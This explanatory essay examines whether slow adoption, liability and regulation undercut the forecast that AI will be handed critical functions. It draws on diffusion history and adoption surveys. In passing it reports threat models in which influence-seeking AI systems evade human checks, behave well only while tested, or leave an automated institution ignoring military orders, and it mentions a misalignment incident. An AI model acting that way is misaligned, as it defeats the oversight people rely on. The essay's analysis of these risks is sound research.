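# Slow Adoption, Liability and Regulation as Objections to the Forecast That AI Will Be Given Critical Functions

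## The forecast that AI will be given critical functions, and the objection to it

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions without a person deciding each one. A bank delegates when its software blocks a suspicious payment on its own, but not when a clerk reads the software's warning and decides whether to block the payment. Critical functions are tasks whose failure or misuse could do severe, widespread or irreversible harm, such as running a power grid or treating patients. Writers on the risks of AI disagree about how far and how soon people will delegate these functions. The delegation forecast is the prediction that people will do so widely, within years or a few decades.

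One group of arguments for catastrophic risk depends on the forecast that AI will be given critical functions. In these arguments, AI gains dangerous power because people hand it over, one function at a time. They do not require the superintelligent system of the better-known arguments, which is far more able than any human at nearly every mental task and takes power whether or not anyone meant to give it any. Critics reply that the handover will not happen soon, because organizations change slowly, regulators demand proof of safety, and courts hold someone liable when things go wrong. Much of this reply draws on *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. On their normal-technology view, AI will change society as electricity and the internet did, over decades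 and under human control.

### Why the risk argument needs delegation

Misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend, already happens. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites an investigation in which METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, classified a recent hacking episode involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face as a "misalignment incident".

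How much harm a misaligned AI system can do depends on what it controls. A flaw that would only produce bad emails in a program that drafts marketing could black out a region if a utility let the same program switch transmission lines. A superintelligence might gain more control through persuasion, hacking or invention, but a system of ordinary ability cannot count on doing so and mostly has only the control that people give it. Anyone who argues that ordinary systems could cause a catastrophe must therefore explain how they would get enough control to do so, and the forecast that people will delegate critical functions to AI provides that explanation.

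Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list the conditions under which an autonomous system could threaten a civilization: capability, freedom to act without approval, access to tools and infrastructure, the ability to keep running, strategic skill, and weak safeguards. Misaligned goals alone meet none of these conditions. If an operator withdraws a system's permissions or restores supervision, the system remains misaligned but becomes less dangerous. They also argue that systems short of superintelligence can become hard to control once people run them at large scale or connect them to consequential decisions.

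Delegating critical functions to AI is far from sufficient for catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate may keep the right to overrule the system, a replacement for it, and institutions able to reverse the arrangement. A single misbehaving system in one control room also causes only a local disaster, and societies recover from those. An anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, expected many narrow systems within five years, each optimizing its own goal, such as managing a power grid. The respondent foresaw "many smaller-scale misalignments" with real economic and social damage, and therefore rated extreme outcomes less likely than someone expecting a single superintelligence would. Such failures would have to happen together to cause a catastrophe.

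The premise also doesn't require people to be reckless. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats delegation as a choice under uncertainty, in which a person weighs a system's misalignment against its superior accuracy or reach. It finds that handing over every kind of problem is rational only if the system's values match the person's almost perfectly, but that handing over particular kinds can be rational even under moderate misalignment if the gain in accuracy or reach is large enough. A hospital, a utility and a bank could each sensibly hand over particular kinds of problem, and society would then rely on misaligned systems in many critical places without any of them having chosen that outcome.

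### The forecast as its holders state it

*What failure looks like*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), is an early and influential version of the forecast. It describes two ways for things to go wrong. In the slow one, institutions use machine learning to pursue whatever they can measure, such as profit or reported crime, and these measures drift away from what people wanted. In the sudden one, training produces some systems that seek influence, and these systems stop behaving well once good behavior no longer helps them gain it.

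The sudden version happens through what Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure". A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack pushes a few automated systems outside the conditions they were trained for. Their failure worsens the original shock, which pushes more systems outside their range, and so on. People cannot step in because by then they depend on the machines. This can happen only if machines already do much of society's work, and Christiano acknowledges that his post "envisions reasonably broad deployment of AI". He adds that faster AI progress makes broad deployment less likely, and that without it he expects similar trouble inside a single AI laboratory. In a short summary of the scenario, Clarke lists law enforcement, running companies, manufacturing and logistics as the kinds of work involved.

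Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders issue an order and find that the automated institution beneath them ignores it. Their authority has become nominal. Formal delegation gives AI the authority to decide. Delegation can also be effective, meaning that a person keeps the authority but in practice accepts what the AI decides, and this kind does not appear on an organization chart.

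Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of economies, states and cultures without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a coordinated grab for power by machines. They observe that these systems serve people reasonably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labor and thought. As AI replaces that labor and thought, they say, the systems stop depending on people, and votes and purchases have less influence. AI also acts more efficiently on incentives that already reward harm to people. Loss of control in one system spreads to the others, as when economic power buys political influence, until people can no longer steer any of them. They expect the handover to AI to happen because firms that insist on close human oversight will lose to firms that do not.

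Delegation bears even more weight here than it does for Christiano. Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to stop the process, so the harm could come about through systems that do exactly as they are told. (They also apply the word "alignment" to whole institutions. Misalignment in the sense defined above concerns AI systems only.)

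The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that rivals in business, war and politics will cede more and more control to AI because those who refuse will fall behind. He imagines a chief executive whose AI adviser is repeatedly right, and asks when the human role will shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead". This would be a clear case of effective delegation. In a footnote, he writes that a company could replace anyone who works behind a computer and has little in-person contact outside the organization, so long as the job carries no legal responsibility to outside parties. Doctors, engineers who certify structures and operators of power plants do carry such responsibility. Aguirre, one of the forecast's firmest advocates, therefore leaves room for legal responsibility as an obstacle, the one critics cite most often, although a doctor who remains legally responsible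 can still approve whatever the AI recommends.

These three accounts assume more capable machines than the bare argument requires. Aguirre writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed top human ability and act on their own across many fields. Kulveit and colleagues assume AI that outcompetes people at almost all cognitive work, and Christiano's influence-seekers eventually become smart enough to evade the checks that people set against them. "Without superintelligence" fits these accounts only in the sense that the trouble can start before any AI far surpasses humans. The accounts are also vague about timing. Christiano attaches no date to his scenario, Kulveit and colleagues write that decision-makers will "soon" feel the pressure, and Aguirre thinks humanity could lose control within years. The objection that adoption will be slow therefore weakens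 Aguirre's account much more than Christiano's.

### The objection, premise by premise

Stating the objection takes some vocabulary, most of it from Narayanan and Kapoor. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is one user's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of use through society. Deployment means making a capability available to users, which does not mean that they use it. The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's existence and its wide use in a given sector. With these terms the objection runs as follows:

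1. AI does harm through deployment and the use that follows it, and not through development as such.
2. In critical functions, a capability reaches wide use only by way of slow stages: someone must build a dependable product, organizations must adopt it and rearrange their work around it, and regulators, courts and insurers must come to accept it.
3. These stages stay slow however fast capabilities grow, because the things that slow them lie outside the AI systems.
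4. Critical functions will therefore stay in human hands for decades.

The first premise is central to the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describe a long causal chain from capability to social effect, with benefits and risks both arising at deployment. This is hard to dispute as a general rule, but it offers little reassurance where the developer is also the user. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, makes this point in a reply to the essay, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), which names the AI companies themselves first among the adopters that matter. These companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone, and put new models to work at once.

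Several obstacles to adoption support the second premise. One technical obstacle is the capability-reliability gap, the difference between what a system can do at its best and what it does dependably. Narayanan (2026), in the machine-learning conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, explains why the gap matters to a buyer. If an AI agent with 70 percent accuracy succeeds every time on 70 percent of its tasks, a firm can assign it those tasks. But if it fails unpredictably 30 percent of the time on any task, it is close to useless without supervision. Other obstacles are legal. A professional who relies on AI must still meet the standard of care, which is the conduct the law expects of a reasonable professional and the standard courts use to judge negligence. Regulators also want evidence before anyone may sell products such as medical devices.

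Opponents tend to describe this premise too narrowly. The AI Futures Project summarizes it as a claim that people will worry so much about safety that they may take decades to become willing to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give safety as a major reason for delay in high-consequence tasks, but they also expect delay in harmless uses, because people have to change their habits and firms have to change their structure. Only the legal causes of delay are weaker in a lightly regulated domain, an area where people can put AI to work without prior approval, a license or sector-specific safety rules.

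The objection depends most on premise 3, without which it would only describe the past. Narayanan and Kapoor state the premise strongly, saying that their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". In medicine, for example, a better model may propose a drug sooner, but it can't make patients' bodies respond faster, and the clinical trials that follow often need thousands of patients and, by Narayanan's figure, 10 to 15 years.

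Many of the other brakes differ from a clinical trial because people can change them. Biology sets the pace at which a disease progresses, whereas legislators write licensing rules and managers decide how much checking to pay for. These brakes are still outside the AI system, as the premise requires. Competitive pressure, the loss a firm or state expects if it delegates less to AI than its rivals do, is also outside the system, but it works against the brakes. If more capable AI increases that expected loss, then growth in capability does affect the brakes, through the people who control them. The two camps mainly disagree about how large this effect is. Narayanan and Kapoor half acknowledge the point when they write that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the systems, but the words in parentheses express a wish about the brakes and can't support the factual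 claim that premise 3 needs.

The authors have also become a little more guarded about claiming that this premise holds however fast capabilities grow. In September 2025 they extended their framework even to AI that improves its own capabilities. By July 2026 Narayanan was defending the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own better successors. He still doubts that self-improvement in a laboratory would transform the economy quickly.

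The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises alone, because a technology can spread slowly through society while a few early adopters put it in charge of something vital. The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive actors will set the pace, and that studying the most cautious ones is a mistake. To reach the conclusion, a critic has to show that the slow sectors include the critical functions in nearly all the places where failure would be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor go some way toward this in their essay, predicting that "slow diffusion will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks". But a norm allows exceptions, and how much the exceptions matter depends on whether they could fail together.

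### Late, limited, or unwise

People who raise the objection often don't distinguish between three claims that need different evidence: that delegation will come late, that it will stay limited, and that it should be limited. Narayanan and Kapoor make all three, and acknowledge this by calling their thesis a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how to treat it.

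The objection that delegation will come late contradicts the forecast only if the delay outlasts the forecast's window, and the two sides are closer on timing than their rhetoric suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take "decades", while the forecast allows "years or a few decades". Narayanan told his audience in Seoul that the obstacles to economically transformative AI, including regulation that forbids productive uses, might take a couple of decades to clear, "but we will definitely get there". A person could accept all of this and still expect wide delegation by the late 2040s.

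The claim that delegation will stay limited is about where the process ends. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organizations to keep control even of AI far more advanced than today's, and expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising machines and specifying what they should do. Their main reason is commercial. They argue that badly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth buying. This argument is reasonable while control and dependability go together, but it is weaker for a system that makes few visible errors and that nobody fully understands, which is the kind of adviser Aguirre has in mind. Narayanan also observes in his keynote that, for "the time being", an AI agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings, and running without supervision. This supports the view that delegation will come late, but it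 is little evidence of where delegation will stop.

The claim that delegation to AI should be limited is not a prediction, and people on both sides of the debate accept it. Aguirre's whole essay argues against ceding control, and in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with some of the most prominent forecasters of rapid change that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems. If anything, the claim is in tension with the prediction that slow diffusion will limit delegation. Narayanan calls a future in which AI owns and runs companies dystopian, whether or not the AI is aligned, and says that preventing it will take policy, politics and a lot of hard work. That work would be unnecessary if slow diffusion were enough to prevent that future.

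### How much of the objection belongs to Narayanan and Kapoor

*AI as Normal Technology* contains most of the argument above, but it attaches several conditions to those parts and uses them in a different argument. A critic of the delegation forecast could easily cite the paper as if it contained all three premises and the conclusion.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome. They decline to give probabilities because, they argue, AI risk has neither a record of similar past events nor a precise model from which to calculate them. That position is defensible, but a median, taken literally, leaves half of the possible futures on the faster side, and someone weighing a catastrophe cares mostly about that half. Even if they are right about the median, a one-in-five chance of wide delegation within fifteen years would be enough for the risk argument to deserve attention.

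The essay excludes military AI because it "involves classified capabilities and unique dynamics". Its arguments about hospitals and courts therefore don't cover weapons or military command, which are among the most critical functions there are. Christiano's disobeyed generals and Aguirre's commander are both military cases. The AI Futures Project counts the military, along with the AI companies and the government, among the three groups of adopters that matter most, and points to $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI developers in 2025.

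The essay's scope is also limited in time. It describes a world with AI far more advanced than today's, and the authors write "We do not know" about what comes after that. They present the whole as a worldview, without a point-by-point defense. In their later guide, they reduce its core to the causal chain from capability through deployment to effect, and call this "a very weak claim". Its weakness makes it plausible, but someone can accept that AI affects society only through deployment and still think that deployment in critical functions will take five years. The objection also needs the separate claim that it will take decades.

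The most important difference is that Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on human control and resilience, rather than slow diffusion, to keep people safe. They address the delegation premise directly, writing that worries about misalignment often presume AI systems that make high-stakes decisions without human oversight. They answer that human control will remain central, through auditing, monitoring and limits on what a system may access, backed by the financial controls and safety rules that already surround consequential decisions. They add that an organization would want to see a system perform reliably in minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. The backstop is resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover, which includes hardening infrastructure against attacks and failures of every kind. Slow diffusion gives these defenses time to develop.

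The argument that slow diffusion alone answers the delegation forecast is therefore partly a reconstruction. This does not make it a bad argument, but it limits the support it can draw from Narayanan and Kapoor. A reader who trusts them on the pace of adoption but doubts them on human control has reason to expect only a delay. Requiring a track record slows the transfer of critical functions, but it also describes how the transfer would happen, since a system that performs well in minor tasks for long enough will pass. A system that behaves well only while it is being tested would also pass. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that possibility and regard it as an engineering problem, to be handled by better detection.

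Their claim about pace can at least be checked. In April 2025 they reported no examples of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks, even where regulation didn't impede it, and named the adoption rate of new applications as a key measure to watch.

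## How learning and reorganization slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor propose watching the adoption rate, but a low rate means little without knowing its causes, some of which may last for decades while others may disappear with the next model. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they attribute much of the delay to learning and reorganization, which would take time even without legal barriers.

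### From a capability to a changed institution

Suppose a new model can read fault reports from an electricity network and work out which lines to switch. A utility can't use that capability until someone builds a product around it. The product has to read the utility's live data, work with its control software, and hand over to a person when the data are bad. Better models make this work easier in some fields, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that language models have made translation software almost trivial to build. But they point out that a social media company's recommendation system, which uses very general machine learning, still needs about a million lines of ordinary code around it. That example is somewhat weaker now that models write much of this kind of code.

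An AI product needs knowledge that code doesn't supply. Experienced operators act on much that they have never written down, such as which sensor reads high in wet weather or which factory to telephone before cutting a line. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers learn such things mainly by putting a product to use, finding where it fails and changing it. Developers must repeat this process in each sector, and perhaps in each organization for complex tasks, because privacy concerns and data rules make it hard to carry lessons from one to another.

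The operators also need time to learn when the product is likely to be wrong. After that, the utility may want to redesign the work. If software plans the switching in seconds, the utility may need fewer planners, more field crews and a new rule about who can overrule the plan. These changes cost money and disturb people whose jobs depend on the old arrangement, and managers can't be sure the changes will be worth it.

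No single manager can make changes that involve laws, public budgets or the training of a whole profession. Such obstacles have blocked new technology in air traffic control for decades. In the 1980s the US Federal Aviation Administration began the Advanced Automation System, a program to replace its controllers' computers and workstations. It gave up most of the program in 1994, after long delays and large cost overruns. In 2025 the agency's acting head was still promising Congress an end to floppy disks and paper strips. Better equipment existed all along, but the agency has to keep the old system running while it installs a new one, and it depends on Congress for money from year to year. More capable computers would not remove either constraint. Air traffic control is an extreme case, though, because the agency has no rival that could modernize first and take its customers.

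### What factories did with electric motors

The best-known evidence on redesign comes from the electrification of American factories. The economist Paul David made this example famous in his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer", written when computers seemed to be adding little to productivity. Pethokoukis (2023) applies the comparison to AI in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, and Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on it.

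Before factories had electric motors, a steam engine or water wheel turned a metal shaft that hung from the ceiling along the whole length of the factory floor, and belts carried the motion down to the machines (Devine, *From Shafts to Wires*, 1983). The entire network turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. Most early adopters put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms in this way.

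Owners gained little from the swap because power had never cost them much. Devine puts fuel or purchased electricity at 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making a product. Some factories went further and gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But even where power made up 3 percent of production costs, cutting that expense by a quarter saved less than 1 percent of the total.

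The larger gain came when factories gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Managers could then place machines in the order the work required, instead of in rows beneath a shaft. Cranes could travel where the shafts had hung, and builders could put up lighter, single-story factories. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Manufacturers are more likely to report good results, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

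Engineers saw the advantage of unit drive long before most factories adopted it. By 1904 most observers expected it to take over for nearly all large tools, but group drive still had vigorous defenders in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine kept its long shafts until 1962. According to Devine, electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the power for factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909 and 78 percent in 1929.

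David gave two reasons for the delay. First, owners had factories that still worked, and replacing them wasn't profitable. Second, although the principle was clear, architects and engineers had to work out the details for many kinds of factory in many places, and they gained the necessary experience only by building them. The second reason is another example of the tacit knowledge problem. The first applies less well to AI because firms already own or can rent the computers it runs on, although old software and job descriptions can also be expensive to replace.

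David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the main productivity gains from electrification to the 1920s. Output per unit of labor and capital in US manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. They attribute this surge only partly to redesigned factories. Electricity from regional utilities also became much cheaper after about 1914. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and hourly wages rose 50 to 70 percent relative to prices within a decade, which gave owners a stronger reason to save labor. Expensive power and cheap labor had therefore also held factories back, so a critic who blames the forty-year wait entirely on reorganization overstates the parallel with AI.

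Productivity can even fall while a firm reorganizes, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve because the line dips before it climbs. Suppose a firm of 100 people assigns ten of them to redesign its work around a new system. Output drops by about a tenth while the wage bill stays the same, and the accounts show no new asset, because a better procedure isn't something the firm sells. Measured productivity recovers only when the new procedure works. *Technological Innovations* (1997) reads David's article as evidence of such a slump in the case of the dynamo, but the figures are less clear. In Devine's data, output per unit of capital fell by about half between 1879 and 1919 and then recovered half of the loss by 1929, but the fall began when factories had hardly any motors.

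If AI follows a J-curve, weak productivity figures could mean either that the technology is failing or that its users are still reorganizing. Firms could also hand many decisions to AI well before the economy showed any benefit.

### Speed and ceiling

Economists often describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped curve. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, trace the practice to Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid corn in the American Midwest. In the logistic version, the share of potential users who have adopted a technology by time t is:

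A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

K is the ceiling, the share that adopts in the long run. The rate r sets how fast adoption spreads, and t0 is the moment when adoption reaches half the ceiling. To find when adoption reaches a fraction p of the ceiling, set A(t) equal to pK and solve for t:

t = t0 + (1/r) ln(p / (1 − p))

The logarithm equals −ln 9 at p = 0.1 and ln 9 at p = 0.9, so going from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes 2 ln 9 / r, or about 4.39/r. That is about 29 years when r is 0.15 per year and about 5 years when r is 0.9. Electric drive was close to the slow case. A curve with a ceiling of 100 percent that passes through 5 percent in 1899 and 78 percent in 1929 has an r of about 0.14 and takes 31 years to go from 10 to 90 percent.

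People who argue about "slow" and "fast" adoption usually have the growth rate r in mind, but the delegation forecast depends just as much on the ceiling K. Suppose two uses of AI each start in 1 percent of hospitals. The first, with r = 0.9 and a ceiling of 20 percent, reaches 18 percent of hospitals in less than six years and then levels off. The second, with r = 0.15 and a ceiling of 90 percent, takes about 22 years to pass 20 percent, but half of all hospitals have it after 31. An observer who stopped watching after ten years would wrongly conclude that the first was the greater change.

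Forecasters can't estimate the ceiling, K, from early figures alone, because while adoption is far below K it grows almost exponentially at rate r, whatever K is. The curve departs from exponential growth only when growth begins to slow. Forecasters who extrapolate a steep start and critics who assume that use will level off are therefore both guessing at K. Both r and K can also change over time. A new law might lower the ceiling for a particular use, and a more dependable model might raise it.

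Another weakness of the curve is that it counts adopters without measuring how much they use the technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies don't follow a logistic path once the measure includes intensity of use. A hospital that lets AI order bandages and one that lets AI set drug doses would both count as adopters, although only the second has delegated a critical function.

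### Have the lags become shorter?

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long countries took to adopt 15 technologies over two centuries, from steamships to the internet. They inferred each adoption date from how use grew afterward, since it climbs steeply at first and then flattens. The method gave plausible and precise results for about two-thirds of the 1,278 country-technology pairs with enough data. Countries adopted a technology an average of 47 years after its invention, with a median of 35 years. The average in the version published in 2010 is 45 years.

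Adoption lags were 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. Half the countries took about a century to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. The trend started long before digital technology, and Comin and Hobijn note that it can't go on forever.

Fink and colleagues extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. Electricity took 49 years, personal computers 14, the internet 6 and fourth-generation mobile networks 2. Some recent technologies that need heavy equipment were much slower. Electric cars took 37 years and solar power 56. Part of the apparent acceleration comes from how the lags are measured. The lag for mobile networks starts at their commercial launch, while the lag for solar power starts with a laboratory cell in 1954. The data also end in 2023, so a technology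 launched in 2009 can't show a lag of more than 14 years, even if some countries take longer to adopt it.

These averages are a poor guide to when AI will be given critical functions, and they could mislead in either direction. They include poor countries that adopted technologies very late, whereas the United States and Britain, which are more like the places where AI would first take over critical functions, adopted them much faster. But the averages only measure the time before a country first uses a technology, and many countries already use AI. The objection rests on the later delay between first use and dependence, which lasted another four decades in American factories.

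### AI as a new colleague

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project doubt that adopting AI will require anything like rebuilding factories. A language model is general and in some ways similar to a person, so a lawyer can consult it as she would a paralegal. They call fitting it into existing work "near-trivial". A hospital that buys a specialized prediction tool must budget for it, connect it to its records and train its staff, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot without asking anyone. A system that worked like a remote employee would extend this ease of adoption to whole jobs, using the same email, documents and software as everyone else.

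A firm could profit from replacing workers with AI even if it changed nothing else, because wages are a far larger share of most firms' costs than fuel ever was. Firms gained almost nothing from the electric motor when they used it as a drop-in replacement, but the potential saving was much smaller. The risk argument also doesn't depend on a productivity boom. A utility that gives an AI system an operator's job has delegated that function whether or not output rises.

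Employers train and supervise people before trusting them with critical functions. A trainee air traffic controller, for example, spends years on this before working alone. An AI system treated exactly like an employee would face the same wait, but one system could go through it on behalf of thousands of copies. How much time that saves depends on whether the next employer accepts the first employer's evidence about the system.

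Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the slow progress of driverless cars to the need to gather experience safely, in small steps. Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project reply that teenagers learn to drive within months, so the delay must come from AI needing too much data. They see no reason for that to last, and treat data efficiency as "a parameter to enter into the models" instead of a fixed speed limit. If they are right, the argument from tacit knowledge is much weaker, because a system that could learn a control room's habits by watching for a week would need weeks of trial and correction instead of years.

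Even if a system learns quickly, the employer still has to find out whether it has learned. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 decisions, a utility needs to see about 30,000 independent decisions without a failure. A control room that makes 50 such decisions a day would need about 20 months to collect them. Some failures also depend on rare events, such as major storms, and faster learning doesn't make those happen sooner. Simulations can provide some of the missing evidence if the utility trusts them. Testing would delay adoption only by months or years, and several utilities could shorten the delay by pooling their records.

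### Friction or missing capabilities

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh Podcast), Dwarkesh Patel dismisses slow diffusion as an explanation, calling it "cope for missing capabilities". He argues that companies hire people all the time, even though new employees take months to train and may turn out to be bad at the job. An AI system with human abilities would be easier to take on. It could read a company's files in minutes and share what it learned with its copies, and an employer who had tested one copy would know what the others were like. Firms still spend far less on AI than on office workers, and he thinks the likely reason is that AI can't yet do the work.

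Patel found that AI models lacked the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that their work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that developers could easily train a model for that. Patel thinks this misses why people are valuable. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, the job contains hundreds of such small tasks, and nobody will pay to build a training program for each. On this view, much of the difficulty that Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to tacit knowledge comes from the models' limited ability to learn.

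In February 2026, Patel put the argument to Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei replied that diffusion is real and that AI will spread much faster than earlier technologies, "but not infinitely fast". His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which any developer can set up easily. Individual developers and start-ups adopt such products many months before large companies do. At a large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve the product, leaders have to justify the expense, and someone has to plan the rollout to perhaps 3,000 developers.

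This example counts against the strong form of Patel's claim. The start-up and the large company can buy the same model, so missing capabilities can't explain the whole difference between them. But Amodei describes a difference of months, in a field where mistakes are usually easy to find and reverse, so the example is weak evidence for a delay of decades. Amodei also sells AI models, so he has reason to blame slow sales on his customers' procedures. He told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year. On the early part of a logistic curve, that would mean an r of 2.3, far above the earlier fast case. But revenue is a poor measure of delegated decisions, and Amodei expected the growth to slow.

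In terms of the curve, Patel thinks that missing capabilities hold down K, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that learning and reorganization hold down r. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, better models will widen the gap between capabilities and use, and adoption will still take decades. If Patel is right, use will remain limited until models can learn on the job and will then rise quickly, in old organizations as well as new ones. He expected models to take another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as humans do, so he is among the slower forecasters for now, but a technical advance could remove his reason for expecting a delay. Amodei expects a shorter lag of one or two years, possibly five, between AI at the level of a "country of geniuses in a data center" and trillions of dollars in revenue. The AI Futures Project expects AI progress to shorten the lag, because more capable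 systems need less data and can help organizations overcome their obstacles to adoption.

Comparing organizations that can buy the same model is the best way to decide among these views, because it holds capability constant. If established hospitals and utilities adopt each new model almost as soon as start-ups do, friction can't explain much of the delay. If they instead fall further behind with each release, Patel's explanation becomes hard to defend.

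## What adoption figures show so far

Both sides of the debate over delegation cite adoption figures. Narayanan and Kapoor stress how little of people's work involves AI, while Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project stress how many people use it. Both can be right, because "adoption" can mean several quantities.

Suppose a hospital gives a chatbot to all 1,000 of its doctors, and 600 of them open it at least once a month. Then 100 percent have access and 60 percent are users. If the chatbot helps with one hour in twenty of the doctors' combined work, its intensity of use is 5 percent. Only the share of decisions that AI makes in place of a person measures delegation, so if the doctors still decide on every treatment themselves, the hospital has delegated nothing. Access, use and intensity make delegation possible, but all three can rise for years while delegation stays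 near zero.

### Workers and firms

The most quoted figures on how intensively people use AI come from an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. In August 2024 they added questions about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) describes that round as the first nationally representative US survey of generative AI use at work and elsewhere. About 40 percent of adults used generative AI, but most used it infrequently, and it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cited the survey in their original essay to show that the 40 percent figure is much less impressive once hours are counted.

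More recent American figures range from 20 to 78 percent, depending on who answers and what counts as use. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog reports the latest rounds of the economists' survey in *Does generative AI save time at work?* Tom's Hardware reports a Gallup poll in *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. The U.S. Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks and summarizes the results in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Allen (2026) compares several surveys, including the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of senior executives, in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*.

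| Reported by | Date | Who answers | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The FRED Blog | Second quarter of 2026 | Employed adults aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for work in the past week | 39.2% of workers |
| Tom's Hardware | February 2026 | 23,717 employees | Any AI in their job over a year | Half of employees |
| U.S. Census Bureau | To May 3, 2026 | Businesses of all sizes | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 19.8% of firms |
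| Allen | November 2025 | Senior executives | The firm has adopted AI | 78%, weighted by employment |

Much of the gap between 19.8 and 78 percent comes from weighting. The Census Bureau counts every firm equally, and most American firms are tiny. The Atlanta survey weights firms by their number of employees, so its result approximates the share of workers whose employer has adopted AI. By Allen's figures, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of US firms and 56 percent of employment. If all of those firms adopted AI and no others did, the Census Bureau's method would give about 1 percent and the Atlanta method 56 percent. Allen calls the Atlanta figure a good upper bound on access to AI tools at work, but it does not measure use.

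Trends are also hard to read because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It had asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and now asks about "any business function". In manufacturing, the reported rate rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159 percent, between the old series and the new one, so growth measured across that date partly reflects the new wording. Growth within each series is steadier. The old rate rose by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, and the new one stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December to May. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study that compared firms' plans to use AI with their actual use. Late in 2025, just over 20 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026. So far, the average firm seems to be adopting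 AI about as fast as it planned.

The share of work hours assisted by generative AI is also rising. The FRED Blog reports that it reached 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1 percent in late 2024. Spread over the 39 percent of workers who had used generative AI in the past week, that comes to about 16 percent of their time, or six hours in a 40-hour week. The same calculation for late 2024 gives about 15 percent, so most of the growth came from new users. The share can change much faster in particular occupations. In the sciences, Bick and colleagues put it at 3.9 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 10.1 percent a year later. But it had been 12.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and such large swings call for some caution.

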